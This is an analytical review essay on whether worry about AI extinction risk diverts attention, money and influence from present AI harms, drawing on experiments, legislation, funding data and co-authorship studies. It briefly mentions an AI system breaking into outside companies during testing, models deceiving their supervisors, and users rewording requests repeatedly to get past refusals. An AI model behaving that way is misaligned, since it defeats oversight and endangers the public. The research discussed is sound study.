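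Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. The second experiment therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment asked all three questions.

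The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
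| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant would they be? | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, about three tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

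Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is statistically significant. The one decrease, in the second experiment, is in the direction the distraction claim predicts and narrowly misses significance, but it did not recur in the third experiment. The published figures for the third experiment imply that the true change in perceived impact is probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. The two experiments differ slightly, though. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one present harm instead of all of them.

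Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally in impact. This was true even of people who had just read about catastrophe.

These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening predictions about the future make people care less about bias or job losses. But participants can give every risk a high rating, while legislators with limited time have to choose which ones to address. The participants also read only a handful of headlines in one sitting, which is very different from years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. According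 to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues did make people choose, but they were studying a different question. They wanted to know which messages about AI would move Americans to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 people then answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages from the set of 18.

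Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message can lower a theme's score considerably, as an odd one about an AI therapist did for mental health. The scores are also only relative, so a message that ranks last may still persuade some people.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and want governments to reduce AI's risks, including extinction. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because this could create political demand for regulation that also addresses larger dangers. In this case, concern about extinction is a reason for campaigners to talk more about present harms.

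They also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. If the public never paid much attention to extinction, the topic can't have drawn much public attention away from other issues.

### Political attention

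Swoboda and colleagues draw on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to people worried about existential risk than to their critics. Grunewald looked at five kinds of evidence from the months after extinction became a mainstream subject: policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, funding, and a comparison with environmentalism.

The policy evidence was the strongest of the five. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. The Bletchley summit's agenda focused more on catastrophic risks, which was evidence for the opposite view, but Grunewald gave it less weight because international summits tend to focus on global dangers.

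The data on searches and Twitter followers are weaker evidence. Grunewald estimated that when search interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by the same amount. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates assume that nothing else, such as a lawsuit or a new product, affected both kinds of search at once, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. Several prominent critics gained Twitter followers faster after the spring of 2023, but some people may have followed them for their views on extinction, which would not bring more attention to present harms such as biased lending.

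The comparison with environmentalism is inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths, yet climate change gets more attention at summits. Rich countries reduced air pollution anyway, but perhaps they would have done so faster if climate change had not competed for attention.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) looks for a change in the political agenda in 74 opinion articles about AI that leading Swedish newspapers published between 2000 and October 2023. Thirty-one made an argument about short-term risk, 11 about long-term risk, and 32 about neither. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of short-term articles grew faster than the number of long-term ones. No politician or campaign group in the sample wrote about long-term risk. The numbers are small, and a single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles.

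More evidence comes from the AI committees that many American states have set up. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the 18 published committee reports with academic research on AI's risks.

| Risk | Share of research papers | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Worse jobs and more inequality | 41% | 44% |
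| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

No committee discussed AI pursuing its own goals, so that fear can't have taken up space in their reports. Yet they said little about environmental harm. They gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks in nearly every part of the economy, and they mentioned no risks in agriculture. In these reports, enthusiasm for AI is a more plausible distraction from present harms than fear of it.

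Bills follow a similar pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that 14.6% of state AI bills in 2025 concerned governments' own use of AI, 11.7% concerned automated decisions and other high-risk uses, and 9.6% concerned employment. Only 2.9% concerned the most advanced models, and another 5.4% were classed as "AI safety". Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states had passed 109 more AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, mostly requiring warnings and protection for children or people at risk of self-harm. California and New York had passed safety laws for advanced models in 2025, but only Illinois seemed about to follow.

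Counting laws can give a misleading picture of legislators' attention, because one disputed bill may take more of their time than a dozen small ones. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, while signing others on deepfakes. But legislators had already debated and passed SB 1047. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which questions the case for existential risk, cites the bill as a sign of how much influence that case has gained.

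Efforts to regulate one present harm, algorithmic discrimination, lost ground in 2026. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against it, and Colorado greatly weakened the one it had passed in 2024. Federal pressure is a likelier cause than distraction by long-term risk, though either would fit this pattern. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws, while listing child safety and data centres among the subjects that states could still regulate, and states then passed many laws on those subjects. The administration also opposed state rules on advanced models, so its pressure did not favour efforts to reduce existential risk.

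Overall, legislators have kept working mostly on present harms. The evidence for this is much better for American states than for national governments or international meetings, where people worried about extinction have concentrated their efforts.

### Money

Organisations that work on present harms did not lose their funding when existential risk became prominent. The grants Grunewald collected include two from the Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations can take a year or more to change direction, so grants from 2023 could rule out only a sudden collapse in funding, not a gradual decline.

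Later figures support the same conclusion. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The total includes grants from the foundations' own budgets, some of which they may have made anyway. Their shared fund is much smaller. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for Gebru's institute, the AI Now Institute and several others, with $10 million set aside for an open call.

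Money for AI safety in the narrower sense has grown far more. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main donors gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
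| All 13 funders listed | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses and counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, which may include some outside AI. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers AI's effects on young people, which many would call a present harm.

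Even so, the expected total for 2026 is about 18 times Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out universities, governments and other charities that pay for work on present harms, and no complete account of that spending exists. But a critic who says that private donors now favour work on catastrophic risk is probably right.

It doesn't follow that the money came from present harms. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes and gets most of its money from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. If they lost interest in AI safety, they might spend the money on malaria or animal welfare rather than on biased algorithms. To show that concern about long-term risk diverts money, a critic would need to find donors who moved from present harms to long-term risk. Total spending on both has risen, so any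 such donors have been too few to reduce recorded funding for present harms.

The imbalance in funding can still matter. In one of its calls for new organisations, Coefficient Giving automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A group that studies unfair dismissals by software hasn't lost anything it had, but it now works alongside a movement that can pay for many more researchers, conferences and meetings with officials.

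### Research talent

The claim about researchers has the least evidence on either side. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the article's critics, who thought students were obsessing over one catastrophe and ignoring many others.

Donors try to attract people to AI safety. Coefficient Giving said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, and it invites applications for training, mentorship and career advice. Money like this probably changes what some graduates do, but nobody has measured what they would have done otherwise. A computer scientist who joins an AI safety fellowship might have studied facial recognition, but might also have gone to a bank or helped to build the next chatbot.

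Researchers could test whether fellowships in long-term AI safety draw people away from work on present harms by following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place, since the two groups should be similar at the start. If those who missed out often went on to study discrimination or privacy, the fellowship was drawing talent from present harms, but not if most of them went into industry. Counting papers or job advertisements can show that a field is growing, but not where its people came from.

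### Who gets invited

The critics' best remaining argument is about influence. Public concern and donations can both grow, but access to policymakers is limited. If a minister invites six people to a private meeting and four of them come to talk about extinction, only two places remain for people with other concerns. The minister may then hire an adviser whom one of the four recommended, and a survey of public opinion would not detect any of this influence.

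The *Nature* editorial made a version of this argument, saying that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate over regulation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominated policy in tobacco and energy too, usually by playing down risks, and that their influence comes from wealth and power. The example of New Jersey's AI committee supports this reply. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outsiders who advised it came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry had this majority even though none of the 18 state reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals.

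The reply is more convincing for executives than for the other people invited. Academics and charities worried about extinction also advise governments, and their places could have gone to a trade union or a tenants' group. Those places could equally have gone to more executives, which would leave present harms no better represented. Comparing attendance lists from before and after 2023 would help distinguish these possibilities.

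Arvind Narayanan once accepted the argument that concern about long-term risk distracts from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He thought this distraction had not occurred in either individual opinion or the coalitions that influence policy. He said that since Biden's executive order, people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

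His examples come from American politics, where both groups have organisations and some access to officials. People elsewhere may have neither. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' fear of extinction leaves out much of the global South, and mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models. It also criticises the usual focus on immediate harms for failing to describe what AI may do in poorer countries. To someone in Nairobi, both sides of the distraction dispute may look like well-connected foreigners competing for access to officials.

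## Do present harms and long-term risks have the same causes and remedies?

Campaigners against biased lending and researchers worried about extinction have less reason to compete for a minister's time if the same law or technical method would help both. Whether such a shared remedy exists depends on what causes each harm. The labels "present harms" and "long-term risks" obscure this because they sort harms by date, and two harms that occur decades apart can have the same cause.

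### Four scales instead of two camps

Researchers who called an issue "near-term" or "long-term" often meant different things by it, as Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found when they compared published definitions. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues as those society was already grappling with, which is a matter of timing. But he defined long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced, which is a matter of technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that the two labels mix together:

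- capability: whether the harm comes from today's systems or from much more advanced ones
- impact: whether people feel the effects at once or far in the future
- certainty: whether people understand the harm well or are mostly speculating
- extremity: how large the harm could be

Each dimension is a scale with many positions between the two ends. The table roughly places three harms on all four scales, and people could dispute most of the placements.

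| | Biased mortgage lending | Surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power | A pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Today's | Today's | Today's or somewhat better |
| Impact | Now, and for decades if families can't build up wealth | Over generations | Within months of the virus's release |
| Certainty | High | Surveillance is certain, but its permanence is a guess | Low |
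| Extremity | Serious for each family | Extreme for a whole country | Possibly extreme for the whole world |

Only the mortgage case looks like a typical near-term issue, and even there the effects may outlive the borrower. The surveillance case involves present technology with very long-lasting effects. The virus could kill people soon, yet most writers would call it a long-term risk because it is uncertain and extreme. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect harms like these because they belong to neither camp. One of their examples is that today's software, which needs large amounts of data, may slowly change what people expect to keep private.

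The labels can also mislead people about what they disagree on. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey suggesting that few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start work on the problem.

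Clearer labels won't remove every disagreement. Someone who believes the worst-off people should come first has a reason to work on social justice wherever AI stands on the four scales. An issue's place on the capability scale can also change over time. In 2020, most people would have called an AI system breaking into outside companies during a test a long-term issue, but by 2026 Anthropic was investigating cases of it.

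### A shared cause

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text that developers use for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

In pretraining, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and trains the model to predict what comes next. Some passages are racist forum posts, and others explain how to make explosives. The training rewards accurate prediction in both cases, so the model becomes able to continue an insult or a bomb recipe as readily as a weather report, even if nobody intends it to.

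Developers can use much the same methods against hateful and dangerous output at each of three points. Before training, they can remove hateful or dangerous passages from the training text. After pre-training, they can fine-tune the model. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Preferred answers include polite refusals to write abuse or to explain a detonator. Once the model is in use, developers can filter users' requests and the model's replies.

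However, the safeguards may need very different levels of reliability. Suppose a safeguard fails on average once in every 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent. An ordinary user will rarely see abuse. But someone who wants the bomb instructions may need only one success and can keep rewording the request. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The same software could therefore give reasonable protection against abuse but far too little against requests for help with weapons.

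Some present harms also come from the training text, but these methods don't catch them. Suppose a model writes reference letters that call men brilliant and women hard-working. Each letter would pass a filter, because calling someone hard-working is harmless in itself. An auditor would have to compare hundreds of letters to find the pattern. This bias has the same origin as the bomb recipe, but its remedy is closer to a statistical survey than to a filter.

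Other catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of AI that permanently disempowers people by undermining democratic processes, a danger that misinformation researchers already study at a smaller scale. A method that helps voters recognise fake recordings could be useful at both scales.

Sometimes a remedy for one harm makes another worse. To catch a user who is learning to build a weapon through a series of innocent-looking questions, a company has to keep and examine conversations, including those of people who asked about an illness or a divorce. Privacy campaigners may therefore oppose a measure that biosecurity researchers want, even if both groups agree about how the technology works.

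### Where the causes differ

Engineers can sometimes remove every error from a lending program without settling whether it is fair. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In the first group 80 would repay, and in the second only 50 would, perhaps because employers have long paid members of the second group less. A program without errors would approve exactly the people who would repay, 80 from the first group and 50 from the second.

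| Policy | Approved in first group | Approved in second group | Would repay but refused | Approved but would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 80 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve equal numbers | 65 | 65 | 15 | 15 |

Under the first policy, the bank makes no mistakes but passes on the effects of past discrimination. Under the second, it treats the groups equally in one sense but refuses 15 people who would have repaid and lends to 15 who will have trouble repaying. The bank cannot choose between the policies by testing them, because the disagreement is about what it owes each group. This is a question of justice, as are the claims of people AI has already harmed, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave mostly outside AI safety.

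More advanced AI will still raise questions of justice, because if researchers learn to make a powerful system do what people want, somebody will have to decide whose wishes it should follow. But that question arises only after researchers have worked out how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, a technical problem that the bank doesn't have.

A bank can check its lending software's predictions within a few years, when it learns which borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Employers that use hiring software likewise never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Still, an auditor with enough records, time and legal authority can usually work out what the software does, because it isn't more intelligent than she is and doesn't adjust its answers to satisfy her.

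If a system designs a drug by reasoning that no chemist can follow, better access to records may not help. Researchers can't yet test their supervision methods on systems that surpass everyone, so they test them on more limited ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a method called "sandwiching", which uses a subject where the model knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert. For example, a supervisor with no medical training might use the supervision method being tested to try to get reliable medical advice from a model. A doctor then judges the result. If the method works, researchers can hope that it will also work where there is no expert to ask. That is an extrapolation, since a model whose errors a doctor can still detect may behave differently from one whose errors nobody can detect.

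### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Present harms and long-term risks may share a cause, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a closer connection, in which present harms contribute to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources for a goal that nobody thought through. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

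Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a faulty trading program, and spreads to connected markets and firms. Feedback then amplifies it, as when governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Eventually the whole system may pass a threshold and change abruptly.

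Kasirzadeh combines these steps in an imagined future set in 2040. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what to do. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that none of these problems would have been existential on its own.

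The argument needs several premises. One is that the harms build up faster than people repair them. A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows what this requires. Let D be the accumulated damage to society in a given year. Then

D (next year) = (1 − r + g) × D + h

where h is the new damage that AI causes each year, r is the share of existing damage that people repair, and g is the further damage that existing damage brings about, for example when distrust makes fraud easier. Suppose h is 1, r is 20%, and society collapses if D reaches 50.

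| Feedback (g) | Level at which damage settles | Years until collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | Never |
| 10% | 10 | Never |
| 19% | 100 | 69 |
| 25% | It keeps growing | 26 |

In the model, society can withstand a steady flow of harm indefinitely unless feedback comes close to the rate of repair. The model also suggests that some work on present harms would do more to prevent catastrophe than other work. In the last row, halving the annual new damage only delays collapse from year 26 to year 37, while raising the repair rate from 20% to 30% prevents it, because the damage then settles at 20. So a newspaper that helps people agree on facts after a crisis, or a power grid that engineers can restart quickly, might matter more than a modest cut in the number of harmful incidents. Nobody has measured r or g for a whole society, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations and better monitoring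 to develop the hypothesis.

Another premise is that a fragile society would fall to a moderate shock. The 2040 story doesn't illustrate this very well, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A reader could fairly call the attack a decisive event that happens to strike a weakened world. The story would support the hypothesis better if the trigger were something societies normally survive, such as a disputed election or a bank failure.

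The premise that the collapse would be permanent is the weakest. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread, but poor evidence that people couldn't recover, since most economies were growing again within a couple of years. Countries can also use their connections to send help, such as vaccines and emergency loans. An accumulative catastrophe that killed millions and took a century to repair would not be existential in Kasirzadeh's sense. Kasirzadeh partly allows for this by offering a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic risk instead of existential risk.

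The weaker version is plausible, and it is enough to connect the two agendas. It also fits Müller and Spielkamp's suggestion that present harms could leave countries less able to deal with existential threats. If so, people who fear a decisive event have a reason to care about present harms too. Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risks through central control of the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends having many bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system.

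### Proposals for a joint agenda

Several writers have proposed ways for the two camps to work together. The proposals differ mainly in how much the camps would have to agree on first.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued that three kinds of action would help with both present and future AI: changing the field's norms so that researchers aim to benefit society, doing technical research on safety, and improving government policy (Baum, 2016). His technical example was preventing unwanted side effects, such as a drone that targets terrorists killing civilians, or a future superintelligent system that trades shares attacking people in pursuit of profit.

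Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the field's existing camps "presentists" and "futurists". He suggested that a different division matters more, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its scientific interest. On this view, presentists and futurists could work together to persuade the intellectualists.

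Baum thinks this campaign should usually start with present harms, because researchers and politicians already care about them. Norms tend to last, so people who learn to ask whether today's AI benefits society will still be asking when more advanced AI arrives. Some may also come to care about future generations. Presentists might object that this uses their concerns partly to recruit people to someone else's. The dividing line is also less useful now, because companies routinely say that they build AI for the benefit of humanity, so nearly everyone claims to be a societalist. The remaining arguments are about which benefits and for whom. Baum expected such arguments and regarded them as normal politics.

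Baum's policy suggestion depends less on shared values. Governments that hire AI experts to write rules for driverless cars will still have those experts when harder problems come. He also mentions wording laws broadly enough to survive changes in technology, for instance by requiring developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society. A court could do little with such a rule until somebody defined "beneficial", which would revive the disagreement over values.

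Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people worried about the distant future should pay attention to the present, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. People worried about the present could in turn use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Both arguments appeal to each camp's existing interests, so neither has to change its priorities to accept them. The gains look somewhat uneven, though, since a charity that helps people appeal against automated benefit decisions may not have much use for a forecast of superintelligence.

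In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a form of cooperation that requires even less agreement. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people often agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. Such agreements suit disputes that hold up urgent decisions and that nobody will resolve soon. For example, countries with very different philosophies supported the same list of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Sætra and Danaher (2023) note in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that the camps might cooperate on algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI.

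This seems the most practical of the proposals, because it does not depend on ending the disagreement. It is weaker when a policy needs details. Suppose both camps support a law that requires independent audits of advanced models, and the auditors have 100 working days for each model. One camp wants them to spend the time comparing how the model treats different ethnic groups. The other wants them to test whether it can help make a virus or deceive its supervisors. The coalition can pass the law without discussing why each camp supports it, but it needs some basis for dividing the 100 days. It might split them evenly, which would at least be better than having no audits.

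Sætra and Danaher offer a method for making such choices. Companies already deal with likely small problems and unlikely large ones together. A chemical manufacturer, for example, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its carbon-intensive business may not survive. Managers often chart each risk by likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate human extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower impact.

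They then apply two principles from the Institute of Risk Management. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should reflect its size, and alignment means that the responses to different risks should fit together. An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways:

- tolerate it
- treat it, by making changes that reduce it
- transfer it to somebody else, such as an insurer
- terminate the activity that causes it

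A company that acknowledged the 2023 statement on extinction but changed nothing for now would be tolerating the risk. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development, which would terminate an activity, at least temporarily. These terms let a critic who thinks extinction gets too much attention say exactly what she would do about the risk instead, so her opponent can respond to a specific proposal.

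The two sides would put extinction in different places on the chart, so the chart can show their disagreement but can't settle it. It also plots each risk separately, as if the risks were independent. If Kasirzadeh is right that discrimination, distrust and cyberattacks strengthen one another, several medium-sized risks may together be worse than any single position on the chart suggests. Under the alignment principle, managers should consider risks as a whole, but the principle includes no method for adding up risks that interact.

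Some people would refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, and others regard the choice of which risks to measure as a political act. Sætra and Danaher recognise both positions and doubt that these critics would try to agree on a chart. They still see a slim chance of a truce on a few policies, which would be similar to Stix and Maas's proposal.

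### Do the two communities work together?

The most detailed evidence on cooperation comes from a study of co-authorship, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept papers that contained at least one keyword from their lists of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

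Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They labelled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers. They then linked co-authors and found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same group. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

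Part of the reason 83.1% of links fall inside a camp is the method itself. Because the two camps are of similar size, random labels would put only about half of the links inside a camp. But two people who write a paper together both receive that paper's score, which makes their labels more alike even if they chose each other without regard to subject. An author with only pure safety papers and an author with only pure ethics papers can never have written together, because a joint paper would count in both records. Every link between camps must therefore involve at least one author with a mixed record whom the analysis placed on one side. A fairer test would label each author by the papers written without the collaborator in question.

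The keywords add noise. In a trial on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but let through 41% and 56% of unrelated ones, respectively. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of two human annotators more than 90% of the time. But the safety and ethics scores still came from the keywords. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias that mentions validation could count as mixed.

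Roytburg and Miller also excluded the 78% of authors who had only one paper, because people who appear once make the network too sparse to analyse. Including them might well have raised the 83.1% figure, since someone whose only paper is pure can't be linked to a purely opposite author. The exclusion matters more for the picture it gives of the field, because 51% of the 4,564 remaining authors had a mixed record, compared with 18% of all authors. Many people who stay in the field evidently use the vocabulary of both camps at some point, which doesn't fit easily with the idea of two isolated communities.

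Roytburg and Miller also studied who connects the two camps. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, although the detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network regardless of the labels, so the result is weak evidence about the division between safety and ethics in particular.

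The measure of distance is more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, against 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, so part of the apparent gap between the fields may be a lack of connections within ethics, where people come from many disciplines.

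The figures make it likely that people in the two fields write together less than they could, but the 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Counting joint papers would also miss a researcher who reads the other field's work and uses its methods without co-authoring, and the study doesn't cover journals or online forums.

Roytburg and Miller recommend holding joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields and exchanging methods. Safety researchers have developed ways to examine a model's internal workings, which could help auditors learn why a program discriminates. Ethics researchers have experience involving affected people in design, which could help decide whose values a supervised system should follow. Roytburg and Miller also want shared tests that require a model to treat groups fairly and to resist users who try to get around its safeguards. Such a test would need to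 report the two results separately, because a model that is very fair but easy to misuse could pass as safe if they were averaged.

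## How do laboratories and governments divide the work?

Companies and governments have had to decide what their safety work covers while researchers were still arguing about it. Many have avoided the term AGI. Some write about "general-purpose AI" instead, and some set limits on particular abilities. Several have renamed or closed their safety teams.

### Writing about general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. The term applies regardless of how a system compares with people, so it covers both a chatbot from 2023 and a system that outperforms every expert. People can use the term without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

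Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific report on such systems. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Its eight topics are criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy.

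"Emerging" includes harms that are already happening, such as criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. But the report no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, all of which were in the first edition in January 2025. Bengio's reasons for the change are that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations scientific panel was going to assess AI's wider effects. That panel issued a preliminary report on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" on 1 July 2026, according to the references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

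It makes sense for two international bodies not to write the same report, but how they divided the topics is hard to justify. Bengio and colleagues cover reliability, which includes a chatbot giving everyone bad medical advice, but they dropped bias, which would seem to include a chatbot giving worse advice to women. The same developer would have to fix both problems.

The choice of subject probably made it easier to recruit people who disagree about AGI. Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term", was a lead writer. Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh helped with the writing, and the senior advisers included both Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton. The countries listed as having nominated the report's advisory panel include China but not the United States.

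More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out the result in *The Singapore Consensus*, which covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes policy research. They define AGI only in a glossary, as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and say they don't consider their definitions better than anyone else's.

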